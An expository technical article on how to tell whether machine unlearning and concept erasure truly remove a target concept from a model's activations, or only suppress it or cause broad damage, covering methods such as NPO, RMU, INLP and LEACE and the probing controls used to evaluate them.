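# Telling Targeted Removal from Diffuse Damage Inside a Model's Representations

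## What an edit can do inside a model

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge or concept. For models that generate images, researchers usually call it concept erasure. Privacy law first motivated the idea. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, but it was unclear what this required of a model already trained on that data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how copyright and safety have since become motives too. A developer might want to remove a private person's biography or the techniques for making a virus more dangerous from a language model, or to stop an image model from drawing a copyrighted cartoon character.

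The target of an edit is whatever the developer wants gone from the model. If the edited model reveals nothing about the target when questioned, its internal state could be one of several kinds. Under removal, the model no longer encodes the target and resembles a model that never learned it. Under suppression, the model still encodes the target, but the information no longer reaches the output. Under diffuse damage, the degradation spreads beyond the target, which may have disappeared along with much else. The difference matters because suppressed knowledge can return after brief further training, and with diffuse damage users lose abilities that the edit was not meant to remove. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to examine what the model computes before it produces its output.

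### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. These lists, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay the same. An activation with *d* numbers is a vector in *d*-dimensional space. A model's representation of a concept is the pattern in these vectors that goes with the concept.

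Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token through all its layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result back in:

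new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. The residual stream holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

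Because layers add to the stream, information stays in it until a later layer actively cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. This makes suppression easy. An edit to only the last few layers can completely change the answer while the vectors in the middle of the model carry the target just as before. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that small changes close to the output scores can distort a model's test results even though its internal features are intact.

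A common working assumption is that each concept has its own direction in a model's vector space. The dot product of an activation with that direction, found by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results, measures how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, reviews the evidence for this linear representation hypothesis and concludes that it is a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The survey also discusses superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes many more features than its vectors have dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, only nearly so, and an operation on one concept will tend to affect others. Superposition remains unproven for large language models, but the possibility of shared directions causes most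 of the difficulty in judging an edit.

Diffusion image models work differently. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design that underlies Stable Diffusion. One network compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers. During training, a second network, the U-Net, receives these grids with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. Generation starts from a grid of pure noise. The U-Net runs repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time, and a decoder turns the finished grid into a picture.

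The prompt enters from the side. A text encoder turns it into one vector per token, and cross-attention layers inside the U-Net bring those vectors to bear on the image:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the image, and the keys K and values V come from the text. For each location in the image, the model scores every token for relevance and takes in a mixture of the tokens' values, weighted by those scores. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion has about 123 million parameters in its text encoder and 860 million in its U-Net. The same U-Net runs at every step, so locating an activation in a diffusion model requires both a layer and a step. For example, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, plot cross-attention activations from the middle of the U-Net at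 step 25 of 50. A concept can also come from tokens other than its name. A prompt about a jockey at a racetrack can produce a horse without mentioning one.

### The model that never saw the data

Unlearning has a formal aim. Divide the training data into a forget set, whose influence should go, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. Then:

edited model ≈ model trained from the start on the retain set alone

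The model on the right is the retrained model. It serves as the reference for removal because no fixed score on the target shows that the target is gone. A model that was never trained on a fact may still guess it or infer it from related facts. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a telephone number, which a model trained without it could still produce because it has learned a great deal about telephone numbers in general. An edited model that scores somewhat above chance on the target may therefore match the retrained model. If it scores far below the retrained model, the edit has gone too far.

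In practice the reference is often missing. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) consider full retraining generally infeasible for large language models, because there is so much data and outside auditors cannot obtain it. Researchers avoid this problem by using small artificial tasks. The benchmark TOFU consists of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all of them, then uses an unlearning method to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Fine-tuning the original model again without those authors produces the reference and takes little compute.

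Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard", the usual phrase for retraining, in quotation marks, with good reason, because someone has to decide what belongs in the forget set. A forget set for Spiderman could contain only the copyrighted pictures, or also photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Leaving out comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue as well would take away much that nobody meant to target. Retraining shows what the model would be like without the chosen data, which for an open-ended concept only approximates what it would be like without the concept. Studies of erased image models mostly use the unedited model as their reference instead.

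### How developers make the edits

Seven editing methods account for many of the experiments on this subject. Four of them apply to language models:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making the forget-set text less and less probable.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes the same way, but the push fades as the text becomes improbable.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) drives the activations for forget-set text, at one chosen layer, towards a fixed random direction.
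- "I don't know" training fine-tunes the model to give that reply, or one like it, to questions about the target.

The other three apply to diffusion models:

- Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the U-Net so that prompts naming the target lead where a neutral prompt would.
- UCE computes new cross-attention weights directly from a formula, replacing the target with something else while holding other concepts in place.
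- STEREO first searches for prompts that still bring the target back, then fine-tunes the model against them.

The difference between gradient ascent and NPO shows how an edit that is aimed at the target can wreck everything around it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), who introduced NPO in *Negative Preference Optimization*, ran gradient ascent by itself on TOFU. The model's general usefulness fell quickly to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. Its closeness to the retrained model on the forget set improved for a short while and then fell as well. The cause lies in the arithmetic. Gradient ascent keeps pushing with undiminished force on examples that the model has already lost, so the weights run off without limit. NPO minimises

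(2/β) · average of log(1 + rᵝ)

where *r* is the probability that the edited model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original gave it, and β is a positive constant. Differentiating shows that NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent push by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). That factor equals 1 at the start, when *r* is 1, and shrinks to nothing as *r* approaches zero. The gibberish is instructive for another reason. A model that produces only nonsense will pass any test which asks merely whether the target still appears.

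RMU acts directly on activations. It computes its loss at a single layer and, as Qiu and colleagues describe, updates only that layer and the two before it. But *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for pushing activations without regard to which features they contain, even though the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep may lie in overlapping subspaces.

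*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) proposes two accounts of what erasure might do inside an image model. It might steer generation away from the concept and leave the underlying knowledge in place, or it might make the model unlikely to generate the concept at all, probably with more damage to nearby concepts. The generated image alone is seldom enough to tell which happened. A diffusion model produces a coherent image even from a meaningless string of letters, so a coherent image with no dog in it, in response to a prompt for a dog, is consistent with either account. Knowing the erasure method isn't enough either. ESD has two versions, one that retrains the U-Net's weights and another that retrains only the cross-attention layers, and it takes an experiment to find out what each leaves behind.

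### Three edits that pass the same test

A model with three dimensions is enough to show the problem exactly. Let each concept contribute one vector to the activation whenever it is present:

- target: (1, 0, 0)
- neighbour: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- control: (0, 0, 1)

A neighbour is a concept close to the target that the edit should leave alone, such as donkey when the target is horse. A control is a concept unrelated to the target, so a loss there suggests general damage. The vectors for the target, neighbour and control each have length 1. The neighbour's vector has a component of 0.6 along the target's, and the control's vector is orthogonal to both.

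Suppose the model reads out a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's original vector, and names the concept if the score exceeds 0.62. Before any edit, each concept scores 1 on its own readout. The neighbour scores 0.6 on the target's readout, which is just below the threshold, so the model does not mistake it for the target.

Edit A projects out the target direction, which here means setting the first coordinate to zero. Edit B halves every vector. Edit C leaves the vectors unchanged but blocks the target's readout, so the target's score is always zero. The percentages below show how much of its original squared length each vector keeps.

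| | Target | Neighbour | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A: project out the target | (0, 0, 0), 0% | (0, 0.8, 0), 64% | (0, 0, 1), 100% |
| Edit B: halve everything | (0.5, 0, 0), 25% | (0.3, 0.4, 0), 25% | (0, 0, 0.5), 25% |
| Edit C: block the readout | (1, 0, 0), 100% | (0.6, 0.8, 0), 100% | (0, 0, 1), 100% |

The target now scores 0 under the projection and the blocked readout, and 0.5 under the halving. All three scores are below 0.62, so the model never names the target, and every edit gets a perfect score on an output test of the target.

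Testing the outputs on the other two concepts helps only partly. After the halving, the neighbour and the control both score 0.5 and the model names neither, so the general damage shows. The model names both after the projection (Edit A), where the neighbour scores 0.64 and the control 1, and after the blocked readout (Edit C), where both score 1. Edit A has removed the target and Edit C has only hidden it, yet the two models give identical answers about all three concepts. The difference shows only in the vectors, which still carry the target in full after Edit C, so any new readout that points the same way could recover it.

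The halved model shows that suppression and diffuse damage can occur together. Everything in the model is damaged, but the target's direction is intact, and doubling the vectors would restore the original model. This is one reason why a poor score on general ability doesn't guarantee that the target has been removed.

### What a clean removal costs

Edit A deletes only the target's direction, but the neighbour still loses 36% of its squared length. For any two vectors of length 1 whose dot product is *c*, deleting the direction of one leaves the other with 1 − c² of its squared length. A neighbour with a dot product of 0.3 would keep 91%, and one with 0.9 would keep only 19%. The loss comes from structure that the two concepts share, so deleting the target's direction will cause it however carefully the edit is made.

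Some edits remove the target exactly without changing the neighbour. In this small space, a different edit takes (x, y, z) to (0.75y, y, z), which sends the target to zero and leaves the neighbour and the control unchanged. This is possible because three dimensions leave enough room to treat three concepts separately. If the superposition hypothesis is right, real models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. When the concepts to be preserved span the whole space, a linear edit that leaves them all unchanged must also leave the target unchanged. Any linear edit that removes the target must therefore change at least one of them, most likely one close to the target. Wang and colleagues have measured this kind of overlap between concepts in image models.

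A fair judgement of an edit should therefore allow for the loss that overlap with the target makes unavoidable. If the neighbour keeps 64% after an edit that deletes the target's direction, overlap accounts for the whole loss. If it keeps 25%, as under Edit B, overlap leaves 39 percentage points of the loss unexplained. The control shares nothing with the target, so any loss there is damage that the removal did not require. Outputs are a poor guide to these losses. If the threshold for naming the neighbour had been 0.8 instead of 0.62, the projected model would have stopped naming it, although the internal loss would still have been 36%.

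### The comparisons that an evaluation needs

As the example shows, an evaluator needs to test at least the target, several neighbours and several controls, examining both activations and outputs for each. The evaluator also needs to compare each result with the original model's and, where one exists, the retrained model's.

| | Against the original model | Against the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
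| Target | How much of the encoding has gone | Whether more remains than a model picks up without the forget set |
| Neighbours | How much they have lost | How much they would have lost anyway without the forget set |
| Controls | Whether the damage is general | Whether the editing procedure itself caused it |

The entry comparing neighbours with the retrained model matters because leaving data out of training can itself change how a model answers questions about other facts, as Bogen and colleagues note. A model that never read about horses might well be worse at answering questions about donkeys. If we compare the edited model only with the original, we blame the edit for losses that perfect unlearning would also have caused.

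The choice of neighbours matters, because an evaluation with controls alone would rate Edit A as free of side effects. Neighbour-selective damage is damage that falls much more on neighbours than on controls. Meaning is one guide to where it might fall. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. They want a model to lose expert-level virology but keep general biology, so general biology is an obvious neighbour. Wang and colleagues use the model's activations instead. For each target, they take ten plausible candidates and three unrelated controls, then choose as neighbours the candidates whose average activations are closest to the target's. For horse, the neighbours include donkey, foal and mare.

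The two reference models also allow different kinds of comparison. An edited model is derived from the original, so one can feed both the same input and measure how far each activation has moved, which is called drift. A retrained model that started from fresh random weights may represent the same knowledge along other directions, so comparing it coordinate by coordinate could mislead. Even drift is ambiguous. Rotating the three-dimensional model so that (x, y, z) becomes (z, x, y) exactly preserves every vector's length and its angles to the others, yet each concept now scores below 0.62 on its old readout. The activations have moved a long way and the outputs have failed, but no information has been lost.

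## The smallest change that removes a concept

In the three-dimensional example, we could calculate the unavoidable loss by hand because we knew every concept's vector. With a real model, a researcher has only activations and labels, such as the activations for 10,000 sentences and a record of which sentences mention the target. Linear concept erasure uses these to calculate an edit to the activations that stops linear classifiers from detecting the concept. Its most precise form changes the activations as little as possible, which makes it a baseline for targeted removal. If another edit harms neighbouring concepts far more than this baseline does, the extra damage was not necessary for linear removal.

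### Deleting one direction at a time

A linear classifier multiplies an activation by a list of weights, adds a constant and decides by the result. Researchers call such a classifier a probe when they train it on a model's activations to test whether they carry some information. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned probes into a removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

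1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Find the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weights give zero.
3. Project every activation orthogonally onto the nullspace, which deletes the part that the classifier relied on.
4. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the commonest label.

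For a yes-or-no concept, each round deletes one dimension. One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe word vectors, using the words with the strongest male or female associations. Before any deletion, a linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance. A small neural network could still recover gender from the altered vectors with 85.0% accuracy.

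Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) showed in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that most of INLP's rounds were unnecessary. They used a single projection, which deletes the direction between the two groups' average vectors. It hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also disturbed the rest of the space less, with randomly chosen words keeping more of their nearest neighbours.

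### What LEACE guarantees

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) explains why the averages matter so much. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear classifier achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whatever convex loss we use to score it.
- The average activation is the same for every value of the concept.
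- No coordinate of the activation has any covariance with the concept's label.

A convex loss is a penalty whose graph never bends downwards, such as the logistic loss used to train many classifiers. Under a convex loss, replacing a classifier's outputs on a class with their average never raises the expected penalty. For a linear classifier, that average is its output at the class's average activation. A linear classifier therefore can't do better than a constant output if all classes have the same average activation. If the averages differ, a classifier with small weights in the direction of the difference will do better than the constant.

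To erase a concept, then, one has to make the class averages coincide. LEACE does so with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is an activation and μ is the average activation over the dataset. W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix (or the pseudoinverse, if some directions never vary). Multiplying by W stretches and rotates the data so that it varies equally in all directions. P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the label, and W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts from x the part that is linearly associated with the concept, converted back to the original coordinates.

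For a yes-or-no concept it simplifies. If δ is the difference between the two class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which we assume to be invertible, then

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The edit moves each activation along δ and nowhere else. The fraction determines how far.

Among all affine edits (multiply by a matrix, add a constant) that meet the three conditions, LEACE makes the smallest change, measured by the mean squared distance between the edited and original activations. Belrose and colleagues proved this for every distance that comes from an inner product, so giving some directions more weight than others would not change which edit is smallest. Because the distance is averaged over the dataset, an individual activation may still move a long way. A small movement may also have a large effect on the output if later layers depend on the part that changed.

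### Four points in a plane

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the formula with four activations. The concept is present in (1, 2) and (−1, 0) and absent from (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The first coordinate is the value of an unrelated property. The second is that value plus 1 if the concept is present, or that value minus 1 if it is absent.

The class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so δ = (0, 2). The covariance matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the formula sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁). The table compares this map with setting the second coordinate to zero and with running INLP, assuming INLP's classifier separates the classes by the widest possible margin.

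| Edit | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −2) | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Second coordinate to zero | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |

One round of INLP makes the smallest change but does not fully remove the concept. The class averages still differ, and a threshold between 0.5 and 1.5 classifies three of the four points correctly. A second round deletes the only remaining direction, which also removes the unrelated property. Zeroing the second coordinate removes the concept and preserves the unrelated property, with a change of size 2. LEACE halves that change because the first coordinate partly predicts the second, so it can replace the second coordinate with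 an estimate instead of zero.

LEACE's edit is an oblique projection, which deletes one direction but does not move points perpendicularly onto the remaining subspace. The earlier edit that took (x, y, z) to (0.75y, y, z) and left the neighbour intact was also an oblique projection.

Because LEACE's effect on linear readers is certain, researchers can also use it to test other measures of targeted removal. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught the small language model GPT-2 the birth cities of invented people, then used LEACE to erase the cities from its activations. One proposed rule calls an edit specific if activations for the forget set move at least 1.5 times as far as those for controls. The ratio for LEACE was between 1.08 and 1.40 at every layer Kaleem tested, so the rule classed a precise removal as unspecific even though probes could no longer read the cities at all.

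### Amnesic probing and its controls

Erasure can also test whether a model uses a concept it encodes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT, a language model trained largely to fill in missing words. They removed a grammatical property from BERT's final activations with INLP, passed the result to the output layer and counted how often the model still predicted the right word. A fall in accuracy suggests the model was using the property.

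The loss of accuracy might also have other causes. Deleting hundreds of directions would probably hurt any model, whichever ones were chosen, so Elazar and colleagues measured the effect of deleting the same number at random. INLP might also have removed something that accompanies the property rather than the property itself. To check, they attached a vector representing the correct label to each edited activation and retrained the output layer. If accuracy returned, the missing label was enough to explain the loss.

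The percentages below are for the version in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which is why the original accuracy is so high.

| Property removed | Directions | Original | Random removal | Targeted removal | Label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 97.26 |
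| Named-entity type | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 96.06 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 96.96 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 96.93 |

The result for coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) is clear. Random removal lowered accuracy by 4 points, targeted removal lowered it by 32, and restoring the label recovered the loss. The result for the dependency label, which describes a word's grammatical role, is much less convincing. INLP removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage. Restoring the label brought accuracy back to only 74%. Full recovery would be about 97% or 98%, since adding labels to undamaged activations raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Even full recovery would not prove that INLP removed nothing else, as Elazar and colleagues note, because the label may compensate for other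 losses.

A model may not use a concept that a probe can read from its representations. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet removing that information did not hurt the model. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it hurt the model.

The results also depend on the erasure method. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for three of the properties. INLP needed between 240 and 779 projections, and LEACE needed between 12 and 45. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in per cent, from the same starting point of 94.12.

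| Property removed | INLP, targeted | INLP, random | LEACE, targeted | LEACE, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74 | 4.67 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 | 4.86 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 | 90.21 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT used those properties. With LEACE, targeted removal did more harm every time, and restoring the label brought accuracy to about 97% in all three cases. Removing the dependency label lowered accuracy by 85 points with INLP but only 7 with LEACE, so most of the original loss came from the size of the edit.

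A concept removed at one layer can also reappear in later ones. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase the coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers had rebuilt the property from information that INLP left behind. Belrose and colleagues therefore used a procedure they call concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn and fits each edit to activations already changed by the earlier edits.

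Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B with LEACE raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal left it at 0.69. An orthogonal method raised it to 3.24. Both methods prevent linear classifiers from detecting the concept, so the orthogonal method's extra loss is collateral damage. Even the smallest change at each layer can add up to a large total, however. After scrubbing with LEACE, Pythia 12B had a loss of 3.20, worse than the 2.66 it would get from word frequencies alone.

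### When the target has a close companion

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that methods like INLP can remove the wrong features, because a classifier trained to detect a concept may rely on features that only correlate with it. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the correlated features don't make the classifier more accurate.

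Suppose one coordinate encodes gender, another encodes profession, and the gender coordinate alone separates men from women perfectly. A maximum-margin classifier puts its boundary as far as possible from the closest examples. If the closest men and women also differ by profession, the classifier tilts its boundary to depend slightly on profession, because this widens the margin even though it doesn't improve accuracy.

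Deleting a tilted direction mixes the two features. Take a classifier with weights 0.6 on profession and 0.8 on gender, and two people who both score 0.5 on profession but 1 and −1 on gender. Projecting out the classifier's direction changes their profession scores to −0.16 and 0.80, so a decision based only on profession, which used to treat them alike, now separates them by gender. If the classifier relied on profession alone, INLP would delete profession and leave gender, the target, untouched. Further rounds can shrink the whole activation to zero.

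To test this on trained models, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers only on examples where the concept had a single value, so the classifiers could not be using it. Removing the concept should have made no difference. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept removed was the presence of negation words. INLP reduced this classifier to random guessing whenever negation words and contradiction were correlated in the data. Two tweet classifiers fell below 60% accuracy. In a synthetic task, stopping INLP early made a classifier depend more on the concept than it had before.

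In all these cases, amnesic probing would give false evidence that the classifier used the concept. The random-direction control does not help, because removing a direction that carries task information will hurt performance more than removing a random one. Restoring the label is also a weak safeguard, since the label of a correlated concept supplies some of the missing task information by itself.

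### Can an edit spare the companion?

Part of the objection does not apply to LEACE. It uses class averages instead of a trained classifier and deletes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept, so it cannot keep deleting directions until nothing is left of the activation. In one test, Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

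LEACE still alters the representation of concepts correlated with the one it removes. Suppose profession and gender each take the values 1 and −1 equally often, and the two agree for 90% of people. If the activation is (profession, gender), removing gender with LEACE turns it into (profession − 0.8 × gender, 0).

| Profession | Gender | Share of people | First coordinate after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
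| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 5% | 1.8 |
| −1 | 1 | 5% | −1.8 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |

Both genders now average zero, as the guarantee requires. The sign of the number still gives the profession, but its covariance with profession has dropped from 1 to 0.36. Among people of the same profession, gender can still be read perfectly from the number. Across everyone, a threshold at zero classifies gender correctly for 90% of people, because it identifies their profession. Training with a convex loss would not find that threshold, since the few people on the wrong side lie far from it and incur a heavy penalty. The guarantee that no linear classifier beats a constant guess is therefore about loss, and it need not hold for accuracy.

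He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is general. Suppose that within each profession the average activation is the same for both genders. The overall difference between the genders is then

(π₁ − π₀) × (average for the profession − average for everyone else)

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of each gender in the profession. If the shares differ, the product is zero only when the activations carry no linear signal about profession. An edit that keeps such a signal cannot hide gender both overall and within professions. In tests on four image models with 85 pairs of facial attributes, He and colleagues found that after LEACE the concept remained detectable among images with the same task label. Their own variant equalises the averages within each task label and accepts whatever the task itself reveals. For unlearning, this may be closer to the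 right goal, because a retrained model can also infer something about the target from its neighbours.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE (called SPLICE in the paper's first version), which removes the same directions as LEACE but also keeps the covariance with a chosen task exactly as it was. In the example above, it would restore the covariance with profession to 1 but raise the mean squared change from 1.64 to 4.56.

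Holstege and colleagues prove that LEACE and SPLINCE lead to identical predictions if one retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation, so SPLINCE does not recover lost information. The two methods differ when the rest of the network stays fixed and depends on the information being where it was before the edit. In one experiment, they removed gender stereotypes about professions from Llama models while trying to keep factual gender, as in "waitress". They measured the factor by which factual gender changed the model's odds of "he" over "she". For Llama 2 7B this factor was 15.71 originally, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE. For Llama 3 8B the figures were 19.02, 7.68 and 13.43. SPLINCE overshot the original value in Llama 2 and fell short of it in Llama 3, so preserving covariance does not preserve behaviour exactly. They also report that SPLINCE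 sometimes fails in middle layers.

An evaluation of any eraser has to score removal and side effects together. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores removal as completeness and the lack of side effects as selectivity, then combines the two with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its combined score is zero.

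### Linear readers and unchanged weights

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, and only on the data used to fit the edit. The layers of a neural network are not linear, and they may be able to use information that a linear probe cannot detect. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) developed an eraser designed to block nonlinear probes as well, and found that this protection made the activations less useful for other tasks. The loss was smaller in more capable models, whose representations keep concepts more separate. Belrose and colleagues doubt that a general solution exists. They point out that, in the worst case, activations could hold a concept in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

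The guarantee is also about activations, whereas unlearning changes weights. LEACE inserts an operation between two layers and leaves the weights alone, so removing the operation restores the original model. An unlearning method alters the weights, and no theorem establishes what information they still hold. Kaleem found that, in some small language models, NPO or RMU had reduced probe accuracy on the forgotten facts to the level of a retrained model. After brief fine-tuning on half of those facts, these models recovered the other half much faster than a model that had never learned them.

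## Probing an edited model for what remains

Since no theorem covers unlearned models, researchers train a probe on the edited model's activations and measure how well it does. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence mentions the target, they:

1. run labelled inputs through the edited model, leaving its weights alone, and record the activation *h* at one layer and token position
2. train a linear classifier on most of these activations, usually by logistic regression, which looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make 1/(1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))) close to 1 for positive examples and close to 0 for negative ones
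3. measure its accuracy on the inputs they set aside
4. repeat at other layers.

Probe accuracy well above chance shows that the activations differ between the two groups of inputs. The difference may not be a remnant of the target, because a model that never learned the target could show it too.

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, removed one class at a time from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used SalUn, a method that retrains selected weights on wrong labels. The edited model never named the forgotten class, yet a linear probe recognised 98.0% of its pictures. The same kind of probe recognised 91.8% in a model retrained without the class. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 92.5% for the edited model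 and 87.4% for the retrained one. Features learned from other pictures are enough to identify most of the forgotten ones, so only the difference of five or six points is evidence that the edit was incomplete.

Habbati and colleagues got a different result using fewer labelled examples. They averaged the activations of five pictures from the forgotten class and assigned new pictures to the nearest class average. On CIFAR-10 this recovered 93.2% of the class from the edited model, 41.5% from the retrained model and 25.5% from an untrained network. A probe with thousands of examples can learn to recognise a class from general features, but five examples are enough only if the class already forms a tight cluster. On CIFAR-100 the five-example test showed no difference between the edited and retrained models.

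### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this tendency with a control task that has no linguistic content. They gave each distinct word a random label from the 45 part-of-speech labels, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which word goes with which label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

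| Probe on the language model ELMo | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network is barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The same could happen when comparing an original model with an edited one, if the edit makes individual words easier or harder to identify.

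Control tasks assume that the activations contain no information about the random labels, but the labels depend on the word, and activations do carry the word's identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its method scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would have made the method the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite.

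A simpler check is to shuffle the labels and refit the probe. Its score on the shuffled labels, called a null, shows how well it does when there is nothing to find. The shuffling has to preserve any shortcut the researcher wants to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which of a model's intermediate states will lead to a right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. For an unlearned model, a researcher could likewise shuffle labels only among sentences of similar length and subject.

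### Information that the output ignores

Even a real remnant of the target may have no effect on what the model writes. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show how this can happen at the last step of a language model, where a matrix *W* converts the activation into a score for every token. If all the entries of *Wv* are equal for some direction *v*, moving the activation along *v* changes every token's score by the same amount, and the softmax that turns scores into probabilities cancels the change. A probe can still read information stored along *v*, although none of it reaches the output. They prove that the amount of information in the activation and the amount in the output can vary independently, so the output may contain no information even when the activation contains a lot.

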